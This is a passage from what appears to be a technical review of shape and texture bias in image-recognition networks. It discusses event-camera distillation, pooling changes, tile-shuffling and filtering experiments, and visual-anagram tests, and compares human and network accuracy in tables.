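| Exemplar | 14.4% | 7.5% | 44.7% | 41.8% |
| Labels | 21.9% | 13.5% | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| BigBiGAN | 31.9% | 17.7% | 37.7% | 55.4% |
| Rotation | 32.3% | 14.2% | 29.8% | 44.4% |
| SimCLR | 37.0% | 17.3% | 29.4% | 69.2% |
| Labels, with SimCLR's image alterations | 40.4% | 23.1% | 34.0% | 76.3% |

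Training without labels does not reliably remove the texture bias, and exemplar training makes it stronger. The rotation network scores higher on shape bias than the network trained with labels, mainly because it gives fewer texture answers. The two networks give almost the same share of shape answers.

The last two rows compare SimCLR with ordinary training with labels that uses SimCLR's image alterations, colour distortion and blurring. The network trained with labels had a slightly higher shape bias, so the alterations seem to matter more than the training objective. It also had the highest ImageNet accuracy in the table, so a shape bias of 40% need not reduce accuracy.

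### Learning from an event camera

More recently, researchers have looked for training signals that already contain little texture. An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so it detects edges that move relative to the camera but not uniform surfaces. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) used a version of ImageNet that others had made by displaying the photographs on a monitor and recording them with an event camera.

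They took a ResNet-34 that had learned to classify these recordings and used it as a teacher for a second ResNet-34, the student, which sees ordinary photographs. The student learns to match both the correct label and the probabilities that the teacher assigns to all 1,000 classes for the matching recording. In simplified form, the training objective is

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{label}}+\alpha\,T^2 L_{\text{teacher}},$$

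where $L_{\text{label}}$ is the usual classification loss and $L_{\text{teacher}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The temperature $T$ flattens both sets of probabilities, so that the teacher's second and third guesses count for more. In the main experiment $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $T$ is 3, which gives the label a weight of 0.8 and the teacher a weight of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. A second student learned from the teacher alone.

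The table compares the students with other ResNet-34s. One was trained on images with added noise, another learned from a teacher trained on edge drawings, and a third had adversarial training, which uses deliberately misleading images. The last column shows the average accuracy on 19 other datasets when the researchers froze the network and trained only a new final layer.

| Training of ResNet-34 | Shape bias | ImageNet top-1 | Sketches top-1 | Other datasets |
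|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.212 | 73.9% | 23.7% | 73.5% |
| Added noise | 0.258 | 74.4% | 25.4% | 72.7% |
| Edge-drawing teacher and labels | 0.270 | 71.1% | 27.9% | 73.7% |
| Event-camera teacher and labels | 0.375 | 69.7% | 28.1% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 0.428 | 72.2% | 30.8% | 72.6% |
| Event-camera teacher only | 0.487 | 53.5% | 24.5% | – |
| Adversarial training | 0.572 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 71.7% |

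People score 0.959 on the same test. Of the seven networks, only the adversarially trained one prefers shape to texture, so the event camera weakens the texture bias without reversing it. The student that learned from the teacher alone scores higher than the one that also had labels, but it is much less accurate, and its larger share of wrong answers may have moved its score towards one half.

Kihara and colleagues argue that sensitivity to changes in brightness explains the effect, since a teacher trained on edge drawings changed the shape bias much less. But the event-camera teacher was also less accurate. It classified only 48.4% of its test recordings correctly, while the edge-drawing teacher classified 55.8% of its drawings correctly, so the event-camera teacher probably gave vaguer probabilities. The researchers reply that if vague targets were responsible, the student trained only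 on such targets should show weaker effects, but it shows the strongest. This reply assumes that vagueness only dilutes the training signal. If vague targets weakened the texture bias directly, that student would also show the strongest effects.

The table also bears on the dispute about robustness, because it compares very different methods. The adversarially trained network has the highest shape bias but the lowest accuracy on both the sketches and the other datasets. Its accuracy on edge drawings was 4.4%, compared with 10.8% for the standard network and 25.8% for the one trained on stylized images. This agrees with what Kim and colleagues found for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Shape bias alone is evidently not enough to predict how well a network will do on unfamiliar images.

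Kihara and colleagues point out that Stylized-ImageNet and the cue-conflict test were both made with style transfer, so the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet is tested on a familiar kind of image. The two sets used different style-transfer techniques, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Kihara and colleagues cut images into patches and shuffled them, this network performed about as well as the standard one, which suggests that it still relied heavily on local evidence.

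The event-camera student did best on the 19 other datasets, but it beat the standard network by only 1.6 points. Each method was trained only once, so it is unclear how stable the ranking is. The shift towards shape also appeared in VGG-16 and ConvNeXt. ImageNet accuracy fell by about 3 to 13 points across five architectures. All five were CNNs, so the results do not show how vision transformers would respond.

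### Widening a pooling layer

Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, tried a method that takes much less computation. They changed the pooling layer of a trained ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50 with the same opening layers. With a dilation of 2, this layer still compares nine values, but takes them from every second row and column of a 5 by 5 square instead of from direct neighbours. They left all convolutional weights as they were and trained only the final classifier on six small datasets.

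They also proposed a way to predict which datasets would benefit. An algorithm smooths away fine texture while keeping strong edges, and a similarity score compares the result with the original. A score near 1 means that there was little texture to remove. For comparison, they tested a network from earlier work with dilated convolutions, which had learned ImageNet in that form:

| Dataset | Similarity after smoothing | Standard network | Dilated pooling | Dilated convolutions |
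|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.999 | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 0.989 | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 0.821 | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 0.810 | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 0.709 | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 0.699 | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

Sawada and colleagues recommend the dilated pooling for datasets that score above 0.8. In their own results, four datasets meet that threshold. The pooling improves performance on two and worsens it on the other two, and the average change is close to zero. The 12.8-point loss on dog breeds is far larger than any of the gains.

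They describe the method as inducing a shape bias, but they infer this from the accuracies and report no cue-conflict score. By Araujo and colleagues' formula, the wider pooling adds only 4 pixels to a receptive field several hundred pixels wide, so it gives the network little more access to global shape. It also changes the input to every later layer, and because the weights stay fixed, the filters receive patterns they were not trained on. This mismatch alone could reduce accuracy on dogs, without any shape bias.

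The network with dilated convolutions is better evidence of a shift from texture to shape, since it improves on all four datasets above 0.8. But it also does as well as the standard network on pure textures, where a network that relied on shape instead of texture should do worse. It may instead have lost the fine detail needed to tell similar breeds apart.

### How much depends on the architecture

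Sawada and colleagues describe texture bias as inherent to the convolutional architecture. If so, shape should be hard for a CNN to learn even when it is the only cue to the correct answer. Hermann and colleagues tested this by training networks from scratch on images with conflicting cues, with either the shape or the texture as the correct answer. One of their datasets consists of large letters made of many copies of a small letter, such as an H made of S's. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture, so the two tasks differ only in scale.

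AlexNet and ResNet-50 both learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training time to do so. BagNet-17 was better at the small letters, as expected from its 17-pixel window. An architecture can therefore prevent a network from using global shape, but ordinary convolutional architectures do not.

The texture bias also remained when Hermann and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with attention over a 7 by 7 neighbourhood in place of every convolution. This model's shape bias was 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the convolutional version with the same training. The attention was local, so the result is weak evidence about vision transformers that connect distant parts of an image from the first layer.

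Architecture makes some difference. Among 16 networks with high ImageNet accuracy, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system had shape biases from 14.9% to 36.7%. The highest was for a network with recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into the computation. These differences are small compared with the effect of changing the training images, which raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% in one laboratory and from 19.5% to 62.2% in another.

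Changing the preference may not require new filters. Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on photographs and used stylized images to retrain only the scale and shift that its normalization layers apply to each feature map. This raised the shape bias considerably. The network had apparently already learned shape features from the photographs but had given them little weight. A convolutional network thus acquires its preference for texture largely from its training images and how they are cropped and altered, and different training can reverse it.

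## Removing shape, texture or colour and measuring the loss

In 2025 Burgert and colleagues weakened shape, texture or colour in ordinary photographs, one at a time, and recorded how much accuracy people and networks kept. They concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture.

### The filters and what they remove

To weaken texture, the researchers used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. If $I(p)$ is the colour at position $p$, the new colour is

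$$I'(p)=\frac{1}{Z_p}\sum_{r}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|p-r\|^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|I(p)-I(r)\|^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\Big)\,I(r),$$

where $r$ runs over the neighbouring pixels and $Z_p$ makes the weights add up to one. The first factor favours pixels that are close by, and the second favours pixels of a similar colour. The hairs in a dog's brown coat differ only slightly in colour, so they blend together. A white wall behind the dog gets little weight, so the outline stays fairly sharp.

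The researchers cut the image into square tiles and shuffled them, using a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt global shape and a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They removed colour by converting the image to greyscale.

They checked the filters on 800 ImageNet images with two scores. The texture score averages two measures of fine detail, the variance of brightness within small windows and the share of the image's energy at high spatial frequencies. The shape score averages two measures of how closely the edges match those of the original. An unaltered image scores 1 on both:

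| Transformation | Texture score | Shape score |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Median filter | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Box blur | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Shuffled tiles, 6 by 6 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Rotated tiles, 6 by 6 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The bilateral filter is the best compromise because it keeps most of the shape score while removing about half of the texture score. But shuffling removes 82% of the shape score, so a network could lose more accuracy to shuffling simply because shuffling is the stronger intervention.

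The scores are also rather crude. The shape score compares edges at the same pixel positions, so it falls whenever a tile moves, even if every contour inside the tile is intact. The texture score cannot exceed 1, so it cannot reflect the fine detail that the new seams between tiles add. Burgert and colleagues report neither score for the 3 by 3 grid or for greyscale.

### People and networks on the same pictures

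The main experiment used 50 images from the ImageNet validation set for each of 16 everyday categories. Each of the 20 participants saw every photograph only once, either in its original form or with one of the four alterations, so nobody could recognise an altered picture from having seen the original.

As in the cue-conflict experiment, each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. But participants chose from an alphabetical grid of written category names instead of silhouettes, so the response screen no longer gave clues about shape. They could also answer "not clear". Every 100 trials, an unannounced check tested whether they were paying attention.

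The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. The modern ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the standard one but was trained for longer and with more varied alterations to the training images. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent CNN, and CLIP is a vision transformer trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions.

| Observer | Without global shape | Without local shape | With weakened texture | Without colour | Accuracy on originals |
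|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% | 95.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% | 93.1% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% | 93.6% |

The standard ResNet-50 keeps about 80% of its accuracy when texture is weakened but only 28% when the tiles come from the finer grid. This is the main evidence for the claim that the model relies on local shape. People are also most sensitive to the finer grid, but they lose much less accuracy.

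Some of the difference between people and networks comes from the scoring. An answer counted as correct only if the network assigned the right category a probability above 50%. When Burgert and colleagues took the highest-scoring category instead, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36% without local shape, and ConvNeXtV2 kept 75%, almost as much as people. The ranking of the cues stayed the same.

CLIP's results are closest to people's, which Burgert and colleagues attribute to learning from captions. But DeiT, a transformer trained only on ImageNet, kept 73% of its accuracy when local shape was removed, less than three points behind CLIP. Most of the improvement therefore seems not to require captions.

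### How many local windows survive the shuffle

A network that classifies images from small windows would also suffer when the tiles move, because many of its windows would straddle a seam. How many depends on the size of the windows. Suppose a window is $q$ pixels wide, the image is $W$ pixels wide, and the grid has $n$ tiles of width $t$ on each side. The window can start in $W-q+1$ columns, and in $n(t-q+1)$ of them it does not cross a vertical seam. The same is true of the rows, so the share of windows that lie inside a single tile is

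$$\left(\frac{n\,(t-q+1)}{W-q+1}\right)^2.$$

On an image of 224 pixels, the 6 by 6 grid has tiles about 37 pixels wide. A window of 33 pixels can start in only 5 columns per tile, which makes 30 of the 192 possible columns, and (30/192)² is about 2.4%. The 3 by 3 grid has tiles about 74 pixels wide, with 42 columns per tile and 126 in all, so 43% of the windows survive. The same calculation for the window sizes of all three BagNets gives:

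| Window width | Intact on the 3 by 3 grid | Intact on the 6 by 6 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 84% | 65% |
| 17 pixels | 70% | 37% |
| 33 pixels | 43% | 2.4% |

BagNet-33 uses only 576 of these windows, spaced eight pixels apart. Of those, 256 stay intact on the coarser grid and 16 on the finer one.

BagNet-33 cannot use global shape, but it should still lose much of its accuracy on the finer grid, as the standard ResNet-50 did, because the grid would disturb nearly all of its evidence. Burgert and colleagues did not test a BagNet, so the size of the loss is unknown. It could be smaller than the table suggests, because a window with a seam near its edge keeps most of its original content. Even so, a large loss on the finer grid is compatible with a classifier that only adds up local evidence.

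The result counts against a strong reliance on texture. Fur survives in every tile, and a window that straddles two tiles of fur still shows fur. A network that identified a dog mainly by its coat should therefore perform fairly well on the finer grid, though it would lose some accuracy because many windows would combine fur with grass or sofa. The 28% figure makes it unlikely that the network relies on texture alone, and suggests that it uses structures of several dozen pixels, such as an eye together with part of a muzzle. This fits both Burgert and colleagues' phrase "local shape" and Brendel and Bethge's description of networks that rely on local features.

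The coarser grid is a weak test of global shape. People can use the outline of a whole object, but they lose only 3.5% of their accuracy on this grid. A tile 74 pixels wide can hold a complete dog's head or a car wheel, which is often enough to name the category. The standard ResNet-50 keeps 83% of its accuracy, which could mean that it makes little use of global shape, or that it uses global shape but can do without it. The 17% it loses need not come from the missing arrangement, since this grid also damages some 33-pixel windows.

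### Seams, easy pictures and training that resembles the test

Shuffling adds something to the image as well as removing something, because the tiles meet in straight lines that no photograph contains. Burgert and colleagues checked the effect of these lines by copying strips two pixels wide along the seams of a shuffled image and laying them over the unshuffled original. They used other grid sizes than in the main experiment:

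| Network | 4 by 4, lines only | 4 by 4, shuffled | 8 by 8, lines only | 8 by 8, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 81% | 55% | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern | 87% | 84% | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 96% | 86% | 91% | 35% |

Shuffling always causes a larger loss than the lines alone, so the lines cannot explain all of it. For the standard ResNet-50 on the 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone cause about half the loss, and for the modern version on the 4 by 4 grid they cause most of it. The lines also interrupt some real contours, so even this control doesn't isolate the effect of the artefact.

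The same difficulty affects Kihara and colleagues' interpretation of their shuffling experiments. In one comparison, they used two ResNet-34s trained with a newer recipe. Shuffling the tiles of a 4 by 4 grid reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 75.9% to 53.8%, while the network that had also learned from an event-camera teacher fell from 70.8% to 37.5%. Kihara and colleagues take the steeper fall as evidence that the second network depends on large-scale shape. However, a network that relies heavily on edges might also be more easily misled by the artificial edges between tiles.

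Burgert and colleagues selected photographs that a trained ResNet-50 classified most confidently, and added some by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens, where there were too few. A picture that a network classifies very confidently probably contains several good cues, so the network can still classify it correctly after one is removed. The experiment may therefore underestimate how much networks rely on each cue in more difficult pictures.

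Their own results for all 1,000 ImageNet classes support this. On average, ResNet-50 kept only 62% of its accuracy with weakened texture, compared with about 80% in the main experiment. Part of this extra loss must come from having to distinguish similar classes, such as breeds of dog. Shuffling on the finer grid still reduced accuracy more, to 24% of its original level, and 88% of the classes depended more on local shape than on texture. Corn, zebras, guacamole, spider's webs and stone walls were among the classes least affected by the shuffling, and most of these consist of a pattern that repeats across the image.

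The standard ResNet-50 may also rely less on texture than the network in the cue-conflict experiment did. Burgert and colleagues trained it on crops covering at least 30% of each photograph, instead of the usual 8%, and Hermann and colleagues found that larger crops increase shape bias.

The newer networks' better results are hard to interpret because some modern training resembles the test. CutMix, for example, pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the areas, so the network sees many pictures with straight seams and misplaced parts during training. Random erasing covers a rectangle of the image. Burgert and colleagues mention this kind of similarity as a limitation.

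The eight networks that the researchers list as trained with CutMix kept between 44% and 76% of their accuracy without local shape, and the four without it kept between 22% and 42%. Two of those four, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNetV2, were trained with random erasing and kept 22% and 42%. This doesn't prove that CutMix is responsible, because the two groups also differ in architecture and other training settings, and the researchers compiled the list from several sources. But CutMix is a simpler explanation than a general shift away from local shape. A network may keep its accuracy on shuffled tiles because it has learned to ignore seams, and still rely on the same local features in ordinary photographs.

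### Medical and satellite images

The filters work on any image, so they can be used to compare subjects for which cue-conflict images would make little sense. The project began as an attempt to compare models for everyday photographs with models for satellite images, according to *Rethinking how models "see"*, an article by BIFOLD, the researchers' institute in Berlin. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five medical and five satellite datasets and rescaled accuracy so that chance is 0 and performance on the original images is 1. The medical networks depended more on colour than the others, which makes sense for skin conditions and stained tissue, though the datasets differed widely and the chest X-rays had no colour to remove. The satellite networks depended more on texture, probably because fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns from above. Both groups lost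 less accuracy when tiles were shuffled than networks for everyday photographs did. Starting from ImageNet weights made the satellite networks up to 20% less sensitive to the loss of texture or colour.

### Comparing shape and texture at equal damage

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (July 2026), Jiang, Luo and colleagues point out that the filters differ in strength, so a network's accuracy can fall either because the network relies on the missing cue or because the filter has destroyed more of the information that distinguishes the categories. They also show that the shape scores measure this damage poorly. Moving a photograph sideways by five pixels lowers the scores substantially, although the object is as easy to recognise as before.

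Jiang and colleagues therefore measured how well the 16 categories remain separated after each alteration. They describe every image by the strength of its patterns at several scales in 21 regions, using fixed formulas instead of a trained network. Then they use the unaltered images to find up to 15 directions along which the categories differ most. If $S_B$ is the spread of the category averages along these directions and $S_W$ is the spread of images within their categories, the separability is $J=S_B/S_W$. The damage caused by an alteration is

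$$\mathrm{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}},$$

which the researchers call the Semantic Degradation Index. If the ratio is 5 for clean images and 4 for blurred ones, the index is 0.2. By varying the strength of each alteration, they could compare networks at similar levels of damage to shape and to texture.

At similar values of the index, all five CNNs tested lost more accuracy after the texture alteration than after the shape alteration. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, which is the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

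However, they had also replaced both filters. They weakened texture with Gaussian blur, which by Burgert and colleagues' scores removes more texture than the bilateral filter but also more shape. For shape, they replaced the shuffled tiles with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly like a funhouse mirror. This avoids seams, but it also leaves neighbouring parts connected. The following figures, for one fixed strength of each alteration, show the percentage of accuracy that each network kept before any matching by damage:

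| Network | Gaussian blur | Grid distortion | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 72.3% | 87.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% | 89.8% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% | 94.1% |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5% | 70.0% | 90.4% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% | 95.4% |
| Average of five vision transformers | 83.6% | 84.2% | 96.1% |

Four of the five CNNs already lose more to blur than to distortion here, so the reversal may come largely from the new filters rather than the calibration. One could test this directly by calculating the index for the bilateral filter and the shuffled tiles and repeating the comparison.

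Another weakness of the index is that it uses up to 512 numbers per image but only 800 images, and Jiang and colleagues measure the clean separability on the same images they used to find the directions. The method can therefore separate these images partly by their accidental differences, and some of the damage it measures may be the loss of those differences rather than of useful information about dogs or cars. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends, but they may share this problem.

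Burgert and colleagues' ranking of shape above texture therefore isn't general. It holds when a mild texture filter is compared with severe shuffling, but reverses when a stronger blur is compared with a smooth distortion. Their narrower findings are more secure. An ordinary ResNet-50 can still recognise most objects in easy photographs when about half of the fine texture is gone, but it fails on most of them when the photographs are cut into pieces only 37 pixels wide and shuffled. Jiang and colleagues did not repeat either test, so their results don't contradict these findings. Both groups found that converting images to greyscale reduced accuracy less than weakening texture did, and that transformers mostly kept more accuracy than CNNs.

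## Tests of whether a network uses the arrangement of parts

Shuffling the tiles of a photograph moves the parts of an object, but it also cuts through contours and adds seams, so a loss of accuracy may have little to do with arrangement. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tried to separate these effects with two kinds of altered silhouette. One kept the local contours but rearranged the parts, and the other kept the overall outline but roughened its edges.

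### Rearranged parts and jagged edges

The experiment was prompted by puzzling results with silhouettes. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, had found that CNNs recognised about 40% of a set of black silhouettes. Baker and colleagues similarly found that VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, had the right label among its top five for 20 of 40 silhouettes. But changes that kept the overall form lowered this score to 3 for outline drawings, 9 for red figures and 7 for white figures on black.

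VGG-19 classified a bear drawn mostly with straight lines as a warplane, a stretcher or a studio couch, which have straight edges but look nothing like a bear overall. In another experiment, Baker and colleagues filled each object's silhouette with the texture of a different object. The network gave the shape label a higher probability than the texture label for 14 of 20 manufactured objects, but for only 3 of 20 animals. They suggest this is because many tools and instruments have a distinctive local contour, such as the claw of a hammer, while animals differ more in their proportions.

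To test this explanation, they took six silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised and made both altered versions of each. Two groups of ten people wrote down what they saw, one group for each kind of alteration. The human scores for unaltered silhouettes come from the other pictures shown to the first group:

| Silhouettes | VGG-19, label in top five | People, one second | People, unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
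| Unaltered | 6 of 6 | 97% | 95% |
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% | 37% |
| Jagged edges | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

This contrast rests on only six pictures, and the top-five criterion hides how much the average probability of the correct label fell, which was by more than half when the parts were rearranged. The human scores also partly reflect how people understood the task. All the participants remarked that the scrambled figures were not real examples of the object, and one described the violin as "some pieces of a broken guitar". That participant had recognised the parts and rejected the arrangement, whereas VGG-19 can only assign one of its 1,000 labels.

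The jagged edges remove a useful cue but also add a misleading one. VGG-19 often labelled the images as poodles or curly-coated retrievers, presumably because a sawtooth contour resembles curly fur. A network could represent the overall outline and still give more weight to the fur. Baker and colleagues recognise that other cues may overshadow a network's shape information, which they call the latency problem. Their conclusion that such networks "have no access to global object shapes" is therefore too strong. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that VGG-19 can recognise some silhouettes from local contours alone, which agrees with what Brendel and Bethge found when they scrambled photographs for VGG-16.

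Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, used a more uniform alteration on a set of animal silhouettes. They cut each one in half along a horizontal line, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves. This disrupted recognition in people but not in the networks. The animal's head usually stays intact, so a network that relies on the head can still give the same answer. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* points out that the method leaves symmetrical shapes unchanged. Black silhouettes can also hide subtle differences in arrangement.

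Ordinary training might give networks no reason to learn spatial relations, but even networks trained directly on these relations don't always learn them in a general way. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* describes networks trained to judge which polygons had more sides. The networks succeeded on polygons with three to five sides but performed at chance on polygons with six to ten, while people generalised completely.

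### Two animals made from the same sixteen pieces

All these tests make a normal object abnormal, so there is no longer an obviously correct answer. Visual anagrams avoid this problem. Each is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. Both pictures have a correct label, but a network cannot tell them apart from the pieces alone.

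The researchers made the pictures with a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, the program estimates the noise twice, once with the pieces in wolf order to produce a wolf, and once with them in elephant order to produce an elephant. It rearranges the second estimate into wolf order, combines it with the first, and uses the result to remove a little noise. After many steps, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other.

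The set has 72 pairs covering nine kinds of animal. A network gets credit only for naming both pictures in a pair. If $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two pictures in pair $i$, $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ are their labels, and $f$ is the network's answer, the configural shape score is

$$\mathrm{CSS}=\frac{1}{72}\sum_{i=1}^{72}\mathbf{1}\Big[f\big(x_i^{(1)}\big)=y_i^{(1)}\ \text{and}\ f\big(x_i^{(2)}\big)=y_i^{(2)}\Big],$$

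where the bracket counts as 1 if both answers are right and as 0 otherwise. Random guessing succeeds on one pair in 81, or 1.2%. A classifier that only added up evidence from inside the pieces would do even worse. It would have to give both pictures the same answer, so it could be right on half the pictures and still score zero.

The researchers tested 86 trained networks. The following table includes the ones for which they report exact scores:

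| Network | Training | Pairs solved, of 72 | CSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | ImageNet labels | 2 | 2.8% |
| BagNet-17 | ImageNet labels | 1 | 1.4% |
| BagNet-33 | ImageNet labels | 4 | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 12 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 17 | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 44 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 56 | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with captions | 56 | 77.8% |

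Scores in the last five rows vary widely, and the best networks came close to the human score. The top performers were all vision transformers trained without labels or on captions. A transformer architecture is not enough for a high score, since ViT-B/16 solved only five more pairs than ResNet-50. ImageNet accuracy doesn't explain the gap either, because SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs as ViT-B/16 with slightly lower top-1 accuracy (75.0% versus 76.4%).

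Some of the gap may not come from arrangement. The pictures are paintings in black on grey, and a network trained on a large collection of web images has probably seen many more paintings than one trained on ImageNet photographs. The score also magnifies differences between networks because it requires correct answers on both pictures. If successes on the two pictures were independent, a network that recognised 49% of the pictures would score about 24%, and one that recognised 88% would score about 78%. Testing the networks on paintings in the same style that share no pieces would show how much of the difference comes from style.

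### What the BagNets rule out

Moving the pieces creates new junctions between them, and a network might identify the animal from these junctions without using the wider arrangement. The researchers call this strategy border hacking, and they used BagNet as a control for it.

Most of BagNet-33's windows cross a seam between pieces. The pieces are 64 pixels wide, and cropping the picture to 224 pixels trims the outer ones to 48. In each direction, 12 of the 24 window positions avoid a seam, so 144 of the 576 windows lie inside a single piece. The other three quarters have different content in the two pictures. BagNet-33 still solved only four pairs, so the seams visible in such small windows evidently gave it little help.

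BagNet-33 may have failed on the anagrams partly because they are paintings. After training on ordinary photographs, it recognised far fewer stylized photographs than ResNet-50 did. Even if the failure is entirely due to its small windows, the result doesn't show that a model with windows of 65 or 130 pixels would also fail, since those windows would include much larger junctions.

It is unclear whether the construction rotates the pieces as well as moving them. The formal description includes only changes of position, but the discussion of border hacking also mentions rotation. If the pieces are rotated, local evidence could differ between the two pictures even away from the seams, because a network may respond differently to an upright eye and a sideways one.

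### Limiting how far attention reaches

In a vision transformer, patches exchange information only through attention, so an experimenter can block this exchange over particular distances. The researchers did this with DINOv2-B/14, which divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. In one attention layer at a time, they let each patch attend only to patches within one or two steps along the rows and columns. For comparison, they let each patch attend only to patches beyond that distance. A separate summary unit, the class token, could always attend to every patch.

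The configural shape score fell sharply when only nearby patches were available, with the greatest loss in the middle layers, but hardly changed when only distant patches were available. ViT-B/16, which had solved far fewer pairs, also depended less on long-range attention. The researchers conclude that early layers describe patches locally, middle layers revise these descriptions using the wider context, and late layers collect the results.

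However, the first condition removes about 95% of the connections and the second about 5%. Away from the edges of the grid, only 13 patches lie within two steps of a given patch, counting the patch itself, and the other 243 lie farther away. A fairer comparison would let each patch attend to 13 patches chosen at random from the distant ones. If the score stayed about the same under that restriction, distance rather than the number of connections would explain the result.

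The blocked "long-range" connections also include some between patches in the same puzzle piece, because two steps is 28 pixels, less than half the width of a piece. The experiment is good evidence that DINOv2 combines information over distances greater than 28 pixels before it summarises the image, but it does not show that the network needs connections across the whole animal.

Comparing the networks' activations works for CNNs as well. The researchers measured how similar a network's activations were for pictures with the same pieces but different animals, and for pictures of the same animal made from different pieces. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, pictures with the same pieces had similar activations. Past the midpoint the animal began to matter more, and by the final layers shared pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, shared pieces mattered more than the animal in every layer.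 These results fit the scores, but any network that labels two pictures differently must end up with different activations for them.

### A higher shape bias without better use of arrangement

The anagram researchers also compared their configural shape score with shape bias on cue-conflict images. Three kinds of training raise shape bias considerably: using stylized images, using deliberately misleading images, and keeping only the most active units in each layer. None of them improved the configural shape score more than modestly. Across all the networks, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variance in the other.

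The researchers then removed the conflicting texture from the background of the cue-conflict images and left it on the object. The same 86 networks showed consistently higher shape bias on these images, which extends the ResNet-50 findings of Wolff and Wolff, and of Tartaglini and colleagues. Masking the background raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylized images raised scores on the original test. The measure of shape bias corrected for how accurately each network recognises shapes, so the increase isn't just the result of ignoring answers that match neither cue.

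They also examined a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images, using attribution maps that estimate how much each pixel contributed to the decision. The important pixels often formed small, texture-rich patches instead of covering the object. The network had become more likely to give the shape answer, but it still seemed to rely on local fragments. The maps alone cannot confirm this, because a highlighted patch may contain a distinctive contour as well as texture, and the map does not show how the network combined the patch with the rest of the image. Together with the anagram scores, however, the maps cast doubt on whether stylized training teaches a network to combine parts into whole objects.

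As further support for their measure, the researchers compared it with four other tests:

| Test | Correlation with CSS | Correlation with shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to noise | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Relying on the object instead of the background | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Dependence on phase, which carries the positions of edges | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Range of spatial frequencies needed for recognition | 0.83 | 0.55 |

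The configural shape score is clearly the better predictor, but sensitivity to arrangement may not cause the other abilities. Networks trained on more images may do better on all these tests for reasons unrelated to arrangement.

### Joining fragments into an outline

Another test of arrangement breaks an object's outline into identical dots. A single dot can't show whether the object is a pan or a boot, so the object has to be recognized from the dots' positions. People are good at this task, which psychologists call contour integration. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 people with 1,038 networks.

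The test images were based on contours extracted from photographs of 48 everyday objects, four in each of 12 categories. A program placed small elements along the contours. In one version, the elements were round dots, called phosphenes, and in the other they were short line segments that followed the direction of the contour. The number of elements ranged from 12% to 100% of the maximum that fitted without overlapping.

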